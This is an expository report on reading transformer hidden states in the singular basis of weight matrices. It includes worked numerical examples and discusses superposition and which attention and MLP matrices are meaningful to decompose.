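# Reading hidden states of language models in the singular basis of a weight matrix

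## Hidden states, weight matrices and bases

The singular value decomposition (SVD) describes any matrix by a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions, and a stretching factor for each pair. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained neural networks, apply it to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer represents each piece of text as a long vector, and most of its trained parameters are in matrices that multiply those vectors. The SVD of such a matrix gives axes along which the matrix's effect is easy to follow. It is harder to tell whether those axes also correspond to anything the model computes with, though it is tempting to assume they do because they make the matrix's effect easy to follow.

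### One token's path through a transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT models, predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the embedding matrix has one column for each vocabulary entry. In the text "The capital of France is", the last token is "is", and the model first copies out the column for that token. This column is the token's first hidden state, h. It has d entries, and d is the same in every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, examines a Llama-type model with 32 layers and d = 4096.

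Each layer then adds to h twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

h_mid = h + attention(h and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

After any layer, the hidden state h equals the embedding plus every update so far, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and a layer can affect a later one only through what it adds to the stream. Researchers say a component "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it adds a vector back. Because components never overwrite h, a later one can erase something only by adding its negative.

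Information passes between tokens only in the attention block. The block contains several heads working in parallel, each with four weight matrices. For the token "is", a head computes a query, W_Q h. For the same token and every earlier one, it computes a key, W_K h, and a value, W_V h. These vectors often have 64 or 128 entries. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, scores that pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by W_O, which brings it back to d entries. Here a head might put most of its weight on "France" and pass on information about that country. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. In the simplest design, a head depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and on W_V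 and W_O only through the product W_O W_V, so Elhage and colleagues work with these two products. The first, the QK matrix, scores pairs of tokens, and the second, the OV matrix, determines what an attended token contributes to the head's output.

The MLP handles one token at a time. A matrix W_in maps h to the inputs of a layer of neurons, typically 4d in number. A nonlinear function f acts on each input separately, and W_out maps the result back, giving W_out f(W_in h). Because f is nonlinear, no single matrix reproduces the whole MLP, so one can decompose W_in or W_out but not the MLP itself.

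After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U multiplies the final hidden state to produce a logit, an unnormalised score, for every entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final hidden state is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, the logits are also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the embedding.

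| Matrix | Rows × columns | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | d × vocabulary | token identity | first hidden state |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | head size × d | hidden state | query, key, value |
| W_O | d × head size | weighted average of values | update to the hidden state |
| W_in | neurons × d | hidden state | neuron inputs |
| W_out | d × neurons | neuron outputs | update to the hidden state |
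| Unembedding W_U | vocabulary × d | final hidden state | logits |

Modern models normalise the hidden state before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama-type models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The subtraction and the gains are linear, so one can fold them into the next matrix. The division can't be folded in because the divisor differs from token to token, but it scales all d entries by the same factor, so it changes the vector's length and not its direction. Below, W is a matrix with the gains already folded in, and Wh is correct up to one positive factor per token.

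A weight matrix does not include the additive bias, which many recent models omit from attention. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes it by appending a constant 1 to the hidden state and adding the bias to the matrix as an extra row.

### Coordinates depend on the basis

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d vectors such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. The basis is orthonormal if each of its vectors has length 1 and every two of them meet at a right angle, so that their dot product is zero. If h = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … in an orthonormal basis, each coordinate takes one dot product to compute, cᵢ = bᵢᵀh. This is because taking the dot product of both sides with bᵢ makes every term on the right zero except the i-th, which equals cᵢ.

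A two-dimensional example shows how a vector's coordinates depend on the basis. Let h = (5, 10). In the standard basis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), its coordinates are 5 and 10. The vectors b₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) also form an orthonormal basis. The dot products of h with them are 3 + 8 = 11 and −4 + 6 = 2, so its coordinates in this basis are 11 and 2. The squared length of h is 125 in both bases, but its larger coordinate is the second in the standard basis and the first in the other.

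The numbers that a computer stores for a hidden state are its coordinates in the standard basis, which is not special in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment. Let Q be any rotation matrix. If we replace every hidden state h with Qh, every matrix W that reads from the residual stream with WQᵀ, and every matrix M that writes to it with QM, then all queries, keys, values, neuron inputs and logits stay the same, because QᵀQ is the identity and so WQᵀQh = Wh. (The division in RMSNorm is also unaffected, because a rotation preserves length, provided the gains have first been folded into the weight matrices that follow.) Since the stored numbers can change in this way without changing any prediction, the architecture gives no reason to expect a single entry of a hidden state to mean anything by itself.

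Unlike hidden states, neurons form what is usually called a privileged basis. The function f acts on each neuron's number separately, so a rotation at that point would change the result. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a single neuron has a meaning, though it may not have one. For hidden states, the interesting directions have to come from another source, and the weight matrices that act on them are an obvious candidate.

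### The singular value decomposition

Every real matrix W, of whatever shape, has a factorisation

W = UΣVᵀ

in which the columns of V are orthonormal vectors in the input space, the columns of U are orthonormal vectors in the output space, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, the singular values. Column by column, this amounts to Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ: the matrix sends the unit vector vᵢ to the unit vector uᵢ, stretched by σᵢ. It also amounts to a sum, W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, whose terms each have a single input direction and a single output direction.

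For example, let W have rows (−4, 3) and (6, 8). It sends (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 10) and (−0.8, 0.6) to (5, 0). So v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (0, 1) and σ₁ = 10, while v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), u₂ = (1, 0) and σ₂ = 5. The vectors v₁ and v₂ form the second basis in the earlier example.

Throughout this report, hidden states h are column vectors and the output of a weight matrix W is Wh. The right singular vectors vᵢ are then the read directions, and the left singular vectors uᵢ are the write directions. The singular coordinates of h are the numbers cᵢ = vᵢᵀh, and W multiplies each cᵢ by the singular value σᵢ to give the output's coordinate along uᵢ.

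For matrices inside attention heads, whether the right singular vectors form a basis of the space of hidden states depends on which convention for the SVD is used. The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values. An OV matrix is d × d, but its output is computed from a value vector of perhaps 128 numbers, so its rank is at most 128 even when d is 4096. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains that some authors keep only the singular vectors with non-zero singular values, while others extend U and V to complete bases. The shorter V does not span the space of hidden states unless it is extended with thousands of directions that W maps to zero.

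The same essay compares singular directions with neurons. A neuron also has an input direction (its row of W_in) and an output direction (its column of W_out), but the map between them is nonlinear rather than linear. Singular directions are also orthogonal by construction, whereas neurons' directions cannot all be orthogonal when an MLP has more neurons than the hidden state has dimensions, as it usually does.

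The left and right singular vectors swap roles in much of the literature, because many papers write a hidden state as a row x and the output as xW. Their matrix is the transpose of the one here, and transposing UΣVᵀ gives VΣUᵀ, so the read directions become the left singular vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, therefore describes the left vectors as the ones a head reads from and the right vectors as the ones it writes to. Ahmad and colleagues also use rows, as do Ferrando and colleagues, while Elhage and colleagues use columns. Under either convention, the factor that multiplies the hidden state first contains the read directions, so finding that factor is a safe check.

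The left and right singular vectors of the QK matrix keep their roles under both conventions. The matrix takes in a hidden state on each side, and working through the transposes gives the same matrix either way. Its left singular vectors read the query token's hidden state, and its right singular vectors read the key token's.

### Features and superposition

The algebra so far holds for any network with these parts. Interpretability also needs the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without committing to any. Its working hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that a hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.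 Some features may need a small subspace of several dimensions instead. The classic example of features as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

The comments published with that paper describe a more instructive case. Researchers had trained a transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear classifier could recover the state of the board from the hidden states, but a linear one could not, which looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, predicted that the model was using a different set of linear features. Neel Nanda then found that the model represents whether a square holds "my" colour or the opponent's, while the earlier work had looked for black and white. Changing a hidden state along these directions leads the model to play moves that are legal on the altered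 board. This is decent evidence for the hypothesis, but it also shows how loosely the hypothesis is defined, since the apparent counterexample was resolved by changing what counts as a feature.

If features are directions, a d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually orthogonal features, but when d is in the thousands it has room for far more that are nearly orthogonal. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that are often active stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When the features are rarely active, it stores more than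 two, with some interference between them. Networks without the ReLU do not show superposition.

This shows that superposition occurs in toy networks. In language models it remains a widely held hypothesis, and the paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses a related problem in the weights, where some connections are by-products of overlapping features, and presents it as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole rather than one output at a time.

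Superposition is a problem for the SVD because a weight matrix has at most d read directions with any effect, all orthogonal. If a model uses more than d features, or features that are not orthogonal, no orthonormal basis has a separate vector for each. Still, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* claims that MLP matrices split into interpretable orthogonal parts, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, report robust alignment in a model whose features they could observe directly. Computing the SVD cannot by itself settle whether singular vectors match features, because a matrix of random numbers has an SVD too. We therefore need other evidence to know what rewriting h in the singular basis of a weight matrix reveals about a model.

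## A hidden state in the right singular basis

Rewriting a hidden state in the singular basis of a matrix takes three lines of algebra, and the result is exact. Let W have d columns and rank r, so that the singular values σ₁ to σᵣ are positive and any others are zero. Extend the right singular vectors to a complete orthonormal basis of the space of hidden states. Every hidden state then has the form

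h = c₁v₁ + … + cᵣvᵣ + h₀, with cᵢ = vᵢᵀh

where h₀ is the part of h along the remaining basis vectors. W sends all of those vectors to zero, and they span its null space, the set of every input x with Wx = 0. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so W acts on the terms one at a time:

Wh = c₁Wv₁ + … + cᵣWvᵣ + Wh₀

Since Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and Wh₀ = 0, this becomes

Wh = σ₁c₁u₁ + … + σᵣcᵣuᵣ

Each term σᵢcᵢuᵢ is the contribution of one singular direction. In the standard basis, by contrast, every entry of the output is a weighted sum of all the entries of h. In the singular bases, the output's coordinate along uᵢ depends on cᵢ and on nothing else, so doubling c₁ doubles the first contribution and leaves the others alone. *A Course on Numerical Linear Algebra* expresses this by calling every matrix diagonal, provided one uses the proper bases for its inputs and its outputs. (An attention score involves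 two hidden states, so its terms pair a coordinate of one with a coordinate of the other.)

The length of the output splits up in the same way. Written out in full, the squared length of Wh is a double sum with one term for every pair of contributions:

‖Wh‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢσⱼcᵢcⱼ uᵢᵀuⱼ

The write directions are orthonormal, so uᵢᵀuⱼ is 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are equal. All the cross terms vanish, which leaves

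‖Wh‖² = σ₁²c₁² + … + σᵣ²cᵣ²

Each singular direction therefore accounts for a definite share of the output's squared length, and the shares add up to the whole.

### A worked example

Let W have rows (3, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0), and let h = (1, −3, 7). Direct multiplication gives Wh = (3, 4 − 15) = (3, −11). The singular bases give the same answer in pieces:

| Read direction vᵢ | Singular value σᵢ | Coordinate cᵢ | Write direction uᵢ | Contribution σᵢcᵢuᵢ | Squared length |
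|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | √45 ≈ 6.71 | −√2 ≈ −1.41 | (1, 3)/√10 | (−3, −9) | 90 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | (3, −1)/√10 | (6, −2) | 40 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 7 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

We can check the first row by computing W(1, 1, 0) = (3, 9), which gives Wv₁ = (3, 9)/√2. This vector has length √45 and points along (1, 3). Multiplying it by c₁ = −√2 gives (−3, −9). The two non-zero contributions add up to (3, −11), and their squared lengths add up to 130, which equals 3² + 11².

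The largest coordinate of h, 7, has no effect on the output because the third column of W is zero. It accounts for 49 of the 59 units of h's squared length, but replacing it with 700 would still give (3, −11). The smallest coordinate in the singular basis by absolute value, c₁, accounts for 90 of the 130 units of the output's squared length. The size of each contribution is σᵢ|cᵢ|, so it depends on both the singular value and the coordinate.

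Null spaces in a transformer are often much larger than this one. With d = 4096 and queries of 128 numbers, the null space of a query matrix has at least 3,968 dimensions. If a hidden state pointed in a random direction, this matrix would read on average 1/32 of its squared length. The rest, h₀, may still matter to the model, since other heads and the MLP read the same residual stream through other matrices. It can also affect this head, because the divisor in RMSNorm depends on the whole hidden state. A longer h₀ therefore shrinks the normalised coordinates c₁ to cᵣ and the matrix's output.

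A very small singular value has nearly the same effect as a zero. When σᵢ > 0, the coordinate can be recovered from the output alone as cᵢ = uᵢᵀ(Wh)/σᵢ. In the example, u₂ᵀ(3, −11) = 20/√10, and dividing by √5 gives 2√2. If σ₂ were 0.01 instead, an error of 0.1 in the output along u₂ would become an error of 10 in the coordinate. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes information scaled by a small singular value as harder to recover, whereas a zero singular value deletes it.

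The signs in the table are partly a matter of choice. Replacing v₂ with −v₂ and u₂ with −u₂ gives an equally valid SVD, in which c₂ is −2√2 and the contribution is still (6, −2). The sign of a coordinate therefore has meaning only together with its write direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by taking absolute values. It measures how strongly a word's hidden state lies along the top three singular vectors by adding up |vᵢᵀh|, each weighted by its singular value. This sum measures strength, but it is the same for h and −h, whose outputs are opposite. In a separate experiment that assigns descriptions to the directions, the paper treats the two signs as separate features.

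The same arithmetic applies to the unembedding matrix W_U, whose output has one entry per vocabulary item. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes how, for each i, the model projects the normalised hidden state onto vᵢ, scales the result by σᵢ, and multiplies it by each token's entry in uᵢ. The logit of a token t is the sum of σᵢcᵢuᵢ[t] over all i, where uᵢ[t] is that token's entry in uᵢ. The paper concludes that when the hidden state aligns with vᵢ, the tokens with the highest entries in uᵢ are the most likely choices.

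That holds if h lies almost entirely along vᵢ, with a positive coordinate. Otherwise a logit is the sum of thousands of terms, which can cancel. Orthogonality prevents whole contribution vectors from cancelling, but not their individual entries. In the example, the larger contribution vector adds −3 to the first entry of the output and the smaller one adds 6, so the entry is positive.

### Why other orthonormal bases mix the outputs

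For any orthonormal basis b₁, …, b_d, linearity also gives an exact sum, Wh = (b₁ᵀh)Wb₁ + … + (b_dᵀh)Wb_d, with one term for each coordinate bᵢᵀh. In the standard basis, the terms in the example are 1 × (3, 4) = (3, 4), −3 × (0, 5) = (0, −15), and zero. The squared lengths of the non-zero terms are 25 and 225, which add up to 250, but the squared length of Wh is 130. The difference of −120 is the cross term, twice the dot product of (3, 4) and (0, −15). Because the two terms partly cancel, there is no clear way to say how much of the output is due to each coordinate.

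Kalman (2002), in *A Singularly Valuable Decomposition*, makes the point more generally. He starts with any orthonormal basis of vectors vᵢ in which the first r span the orthogonal complement of W's null space and the rest span the null space. For each of the first r, he defines uᵢ as the unit vector along Wvᵢ. W is diagonal with respect to the v's and u's for any such basis, but the u's are usually not orthogonal to each other. Kalman calls choosing the v's so that the u's are orthogonal "the key point".

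The right singular basis is almost the only orthonormal basis whose outputs under W are mutually orthogonal. Suppose b₁, …, b_d is any such basis. If we sort its vectors by the lengths σᵢ of their outputs Wbᵢ, from longest to shortest, and divide each non-zero output by its length, the result satisfies the definition of an SVD, so the bᵢ are right singular vectors. The basis is therefore unique except for the signs of its vectors and the choice of axes where several singular values are equal. For a rotation, all the singular values are 1, so every orthonormal basis is a singular basis.

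*We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition* (Austin, 2009) illustrates this with a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height and so turns a square grid into a slanted one. If the grid is rotated by 60 degrees before the shear, the lines of its image are almost perpendicular, and at about 58.28 degrees they are exactly perpendicular. At that angle, the sides of the rotated grid are the read directions, and the sides of its image are the write directions.

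### The input that W stretches most

The norm identity makes it easy to prove that no unit input gives a longer output than v₁. If h has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, including those in the null space. Therefore

‖Wh‖² = σ₁²c₁² + … + σᵣ²cᵣ² ≤ σ₁²(c₁² + … + cᵣ²) ≤ σ₁²

and h = v₁ reaches this bound, because its first coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. Kalman adds that only multiples of v₁ reach it, which is true if σ₁ is strictly larger than σ₂. The same argument, restricted to inputs orthogonal to v₁, shows that v₂ has the longest output among those, and so on down the list.

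As Kalman describes, W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid whose half-axes point along the uᵢ and have lengths σᵢ. In the example, W maps the unit sphere in three dimensions to a filled ellipse with half-axes of about 6.71 and 2.24. The points inside the ellipse come from inputs with a nonzero component along (0, 0, 1), which W maps to zero.

One can also run the argument in the other direction and construct an SVD by maximisation, as *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* does. Choose v₁ as a unit vector with the longest possible output, then v₂ as the best unit vector orthogonal to v₁, and continue until all the remaining outputs are zero. The v's are orthonormal by construction, but the outputs still need a proof. Rotate v₁ towards v₂ by a small angle t, which gives the unit vector v₁cos t + v₂sin t. The squared length of its output is

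‖Wv₁‖²cos²t + ‖Wv₂‖²sin²t + 2 sin t cos t (Wv₁)ᵀ(Wv₂)

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is 2(Wv₁)ᵀ(Wv₂). If the slope were not zero, a small rotation one way or the other would produce a longer output than Wv₁, which contradicts the choice of v₁. So Wv₁ and Wv₂ are orthogonal, and the same reasoning applies to every later pair.

### The best approximation of lower rank

Keeping only the first k terms of the sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … gives a matrix W_k of rank k (assuming k is less than r). By the Eckart-Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) treats finding the closest matrix as a least-squares problem and shows that a solution always exists and is usually unique. The distance it uses is now called the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the difference's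 squared entries. The smallest possible distance is √(σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ²).

W_k is also optimal in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any input. The proof uses only the norm identity. The largest singular value of W − W_k is σₖ₊₁, so the error of W_k is σₖ₊₁. Let B be any matrix of rank at most k. The vectors v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span a space of k + 1 dimensions, so B must send some unit vector x in that space to zero. Then (W − B)x = Wx, and ‖Wx‖² = σ₁²c₁² + … + σₖ₊₁²cₖ₊₁². This is at least σₖ₊₁², since the squared coordinates add up to 1 and no σ in the sum is smaller than σₖ₊₁. B therefore has an error of at least σₖ₊₁.

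The best rank-one approximation of the example W has rows (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (4.5, 4.5, 0). The squared entries of W add up to 50, and those of the difference between W and the approximation add up to 5, so in this sense the approximation keeps 90% of the matrix. But it maps h to (−3, −9) instead of (3, −11), and the squared length of the error is 40/130, or about 31%, of that of the correct output. It maps the input (1, −1, 0) to zero, so the entire output is lost.

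*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* says that capturing most of the large singular values explains most of what a matrix does. That is fair if inputs point in all directions equally often, since the average loss in squared length is then the 10% that the entries suggest, but we have no reason to expect hidden states to be spread that evenly. The theorem is about the matrix alone, whereas principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. So even though the approximation is optimal, anyone who discards small singular values in a language model needs to check the effect on real text.

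### Singular vectors and eigenvectors

This basis does not consist of eigenvectors because the matrix W above has none. An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a non-zero vector x whose output is a multiple of x, Ax = λx, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. W has two rows and three columns, so its inputs and outputs are in different spaces. Most weight matrices in a transformer lack eigenvectors for the same reason.

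Removing the zero column leaves a square matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* also uses as an example. It is not symmetric, and the two decompositions differ in every respect. Applied to the first two entries of h, (1, −3), they give:

| | Eigendecomposition of A | SVD of A |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | 5 and 3 | √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24 |
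| Input directions | (0, 1) and (1, −2) | (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 |
| Output directions | the same as the inputs | (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10 |
| Terms for the input (1, −3) | (0, −5) and (3, −6) | (−3, −9) and (6, −2) |
| Sum of their squared lengths | 70 | 130 |

Both pairs of terms add up to (3, −11), which has squared length 130. The squared lengths of the two SVD terms add up to 130, but the eigenvector terms also need a cross term. Because the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, dot products with them do not give the input's coordinates along them. The largest eigenvalue, 5, also understates how much A can stretch an input, since A stretches (1, 1) by a factor of about 6.71.

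The textbook chapter gives a more extreme example. A 4 × 4 matrix with 1, 2 and 3 just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 3, 2, 1 and 0, but all four of its eigenvalues are zero. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 1/60,000 moves the eigenvalues to a circle of radius 1/10 in the complex plane, while only the zero singular value changes, to 1/60,000. In general, no singular value changes by more than the size of the change in the matrix, but this bound does not cover the singular vectors.

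The SVD uses separate bases for inputs and outputs instead of a single basis for both. Driscoll and Braun, in *Singular value decomposition*, describe this as the tradeoff for making both bases orthogonal. Sometimes a single basis is more useful. The OV matrix of an attention head is square and maps hidden states to updates of hidden states, so an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a direction that the head preserves. A right singular vector with a large singular value may be mapped to a completely different direction.

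The singular value decomposition and the eigendecomposition of A coincide only when A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If A is symmetric but has negative eigenvalues, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For any matrix W, the right singular vectors are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix WᵀW, with eigenvalues σᵢ². In the example, WᵀW has rows (25, 20, 0), (20, 25, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its eigenvalues are 45, 5 and 0.

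Finding the SVD through WᵀW is convenient by hand but can be inaccurate on a computer, because squaring the singular values increases the ratio between the largest and the smallest. Kalman gives an example of a least-squares problem whose matrix has singular values from about 60 down to about 10⁻⁸. A solution computed from the SVD misses its target by about 0.00004, while one computed by first multiplying the matrix by its transpose misses by about 52, a little over half the length of the target. Numerical software therefore finds the SVD without forming WᵀW.

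### The identity holds for every matrix

Everything derived above follows from the theorem that any real matrix has an SVD (Martin and Porter, 2011, *The Extraordinary SVD*), so it applies equally to a matrix of random numbers. Before training, when a model's weights are random, its hidden states already split into singular coordinates, its outputs are sums of orthogonal contributions, and truncation gives the best approximation. None of these facts is therefore evidence that a model has learned anything. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes the algebra correctly when it calls the singular directions of the unembedding matrix the fundamental axes of token selection, but a random unembedding matrix has such axes too, and their top tokens would be arbitrary.

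The identity also doesn't determine which directions the rest of the model uses. In the example, suppose that earlier layers add (1, 0, 0) to the residual stream when a text is in French and (0, −1, 0) when it is formal, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. The hidden state (1, −3, 7) then represents French with strength 1 and formality with strength 3, plus something along the third axis. Its first singular coordinate is the strength of French minus that of formality, divided by √2, and its second is their sum divided by √2, so neither coordinate measures French alone. If the features instead lay exactly along v₁ and v₂, each coordinate would measure one feature, but W, h and all the numbers in the first table would be the same. W and h alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

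The null space is a partial exception, since it shows that the output of a particular model's W cannot depend on the direction of h₀, whatever h₀ represents. But this would also hold if the weights were random, so it is not evidence of what the model learned. Evidence about learning has to come from a result that could have been different, such as a coordinate that is large on French texts and small on others. Even then, the model might not use the coordinate. Ahmad and colleagues find interpretable correlations between singular directions and behaviour on a task, but say that these do not establish that the directions cause the model's predictions. They argue that if a few directions do cause a behaviour, altering them should change the logits in a controlled way and leave other computations intact.

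## Which matrix to decompose in a transformer

The singular basis for a hidden state depends on which weight matrix multiplies it, and many matrices multiply the same hidden state. In a Llama-type model with d = 4096 and 32 heads per layer, each head multiplies the hidden state by separate query, key and value matrices. A hidden state entering one attention block therefore has 96 sets of singular coordinates, each covering at most 128 dimensions, not counting those from the MLP.

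The table lists the usual candidates. "Hidden state" in it means the normalised hidden state that the block receives.

| Matrix | Right singular vectors live in | Left singular vectors live in | Where the linear reduction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_V | hidden states of the attended token | values (head size) | the attention weights |
| OV matrix, W_O W_V | hidden states of the attended token | updates to the current token | the attention weights |
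| QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K | hidden states of the key token | hidden states of the query token | softmax over the scores |
| W_in | hidden states | neuron inputs | the nonlinear function f |
| W_out | neuron outputs | updates to the hidden state | f, which has already acted |
| W_U | final hidden states | logits | softmax over the vocabulary |

### Multiplying a head's weights first

One could decompose W_Q and W_K separately, and their right singular vectors would be directions in the space of hidden states, as we want. The trouble is that the model's behaviour does not determine those directions. Let A be any invertible matrix of the head's size. Replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The product of the new matrices is

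(AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K

so every attention score stays the same on every text. The separate matrices now have different singular vectors, though. Take a head of size 2 that reads three-dimensional hidden states, and let A have rows (1.5, 0) and (2, 5):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0) |
| Rows of W_K | (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 15) | (2, 0, −4) and (0, 0, 3) |
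| Read directions of W_Q | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 |
| Rows of W_QᵀW_K | (6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 15), (0, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 15), (0, 0, 0) |

The new W_Q is the matrix W from the worked example in the previous section. Both versions read from the same plane, because no choice of A can change the null space of W_Q. If W_Q has full rank, a suitable A gives AW_Q any orthonormal basis of that plane as its right singular vectors, with any positive singular values. The SVD of W_Q therefore identifies the subspace that W_Q reads, but the rest of it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. The QK matrix does not depend on that choice, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) bases its analysis of heads on this property.

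The arbitrary coordinates can matter in practice. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some of a head's stored keys based on the angles between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two sets of weights can compute the same function with different angles between their keys, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens. The paper questions whether those angles can explain why KeyDiff works, not whether it works.

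The argument for values is similar. Replacing W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_OA⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V unchanged. The head's output is also unchanged, because a weighted average of the vectors AW_Vh is A times the weighted average of the vectors W_Vh. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses this freedom with A restricted to rotations. A rotation changes only the left singular vectors of W_V, since (AU)ΣVᵀ is an SVD of AW_V, but a stretch or a shear usually changes the right ones as well. W_V and the OV matrix would have the same read directions and non-zero singular values if W_O had orthonormal columns, but the architecture doesn't require this.

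Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) notes that all heads in a group must then use the same A. Each query head still has its own QK matrix, and the reason for decomposing the product is the same.

### What attention does to the coordinates

Suppose the current token gives weights a₁, a₂, … to tokens with hidden states h₁, h₂, …. With the singular vectors of the OV matrix, the head's output is

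Σᵢ σᵢ(a₁vᵢᵀh₁ + a₂vᵢᵀh₂ + …)uᵢ

so each singular coordinate of the average is the average of the tokens' coordinates. This is exact for fixed attention weights. The weights themselves depend on the hidden states through the QK matrix, so a change to h₂ can alter a₁ as well as the second term. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* accordingly describes a head with separate query, key and value directions: the first two affect how much a token passes on, and the third affects what it passes on.

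The QK matrix maps two hidden states to a score, the sum over i of σᵢ(uᵢᵀh_q)(vᵢᵀh_k), where h_q belongs to the query token and h_k to the key token. Softmax normalizes the scores of all the keys for one query, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the resulting attention weights. So if every key has the same coordinate along vᵢ, the i-th term has no effect, however large σᵢ is.

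*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to rank singular directions by σᵢ times the geometric mean of the variances of the query-side and key-side coordinates. The key-side variance makes sense for the reason just given, but the query-side variance is harder to defend. If all queries have the same non-zero coordinate along uᵢ while the keys differ along vᵢ, the term still raises the scores of some keys relative to others, but this ranking gives it zero importance.

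### MLP input and output matrices

The right singular vectors of W_in are directions in the space of hidden states, and its left singular vectors are patterns over neurons. The input to neuron j, often called its pre-activation, is

zⱼ = σ₁c₁u₁[j] + σ₂c₂u₂[j] + … + bⱼ

where uᵢ[j] is the neuron's entry in uᵢ and bⱼ is its bias. Up to here each singular direction makes a separate contribution. The neuron then outputs f(zⱼ), and f of a sum is not the sum of the f's.

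We can see the mixing by treating W in the earlier example as the input matrix of two neurons. The two contributions, (−3, −9) and (6, −2), add up to (3, −11), so if f is ReLU, the neurons output (3, 0). Removing the first contribution raises the first neuron's output from 3 to 6, even though ReLU applied to that contribution alone gives (0, 0). Doubling it lowers the output to 0, and doubling it again has no effect. How much c₁ matters to a neuron depends on the other coordinates, so the singular basis of W_in simplifies the input to the neurons but not the MLP as a whole.

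For a ReLU MLP without biases, the output for a given token equals W_out D W_in h, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The matrix W_out D W_in is d × d and has read and write directions in the residual stream, like an OV matrix. But D depends on which neurons are active, so different tokens generally have different singular bases.

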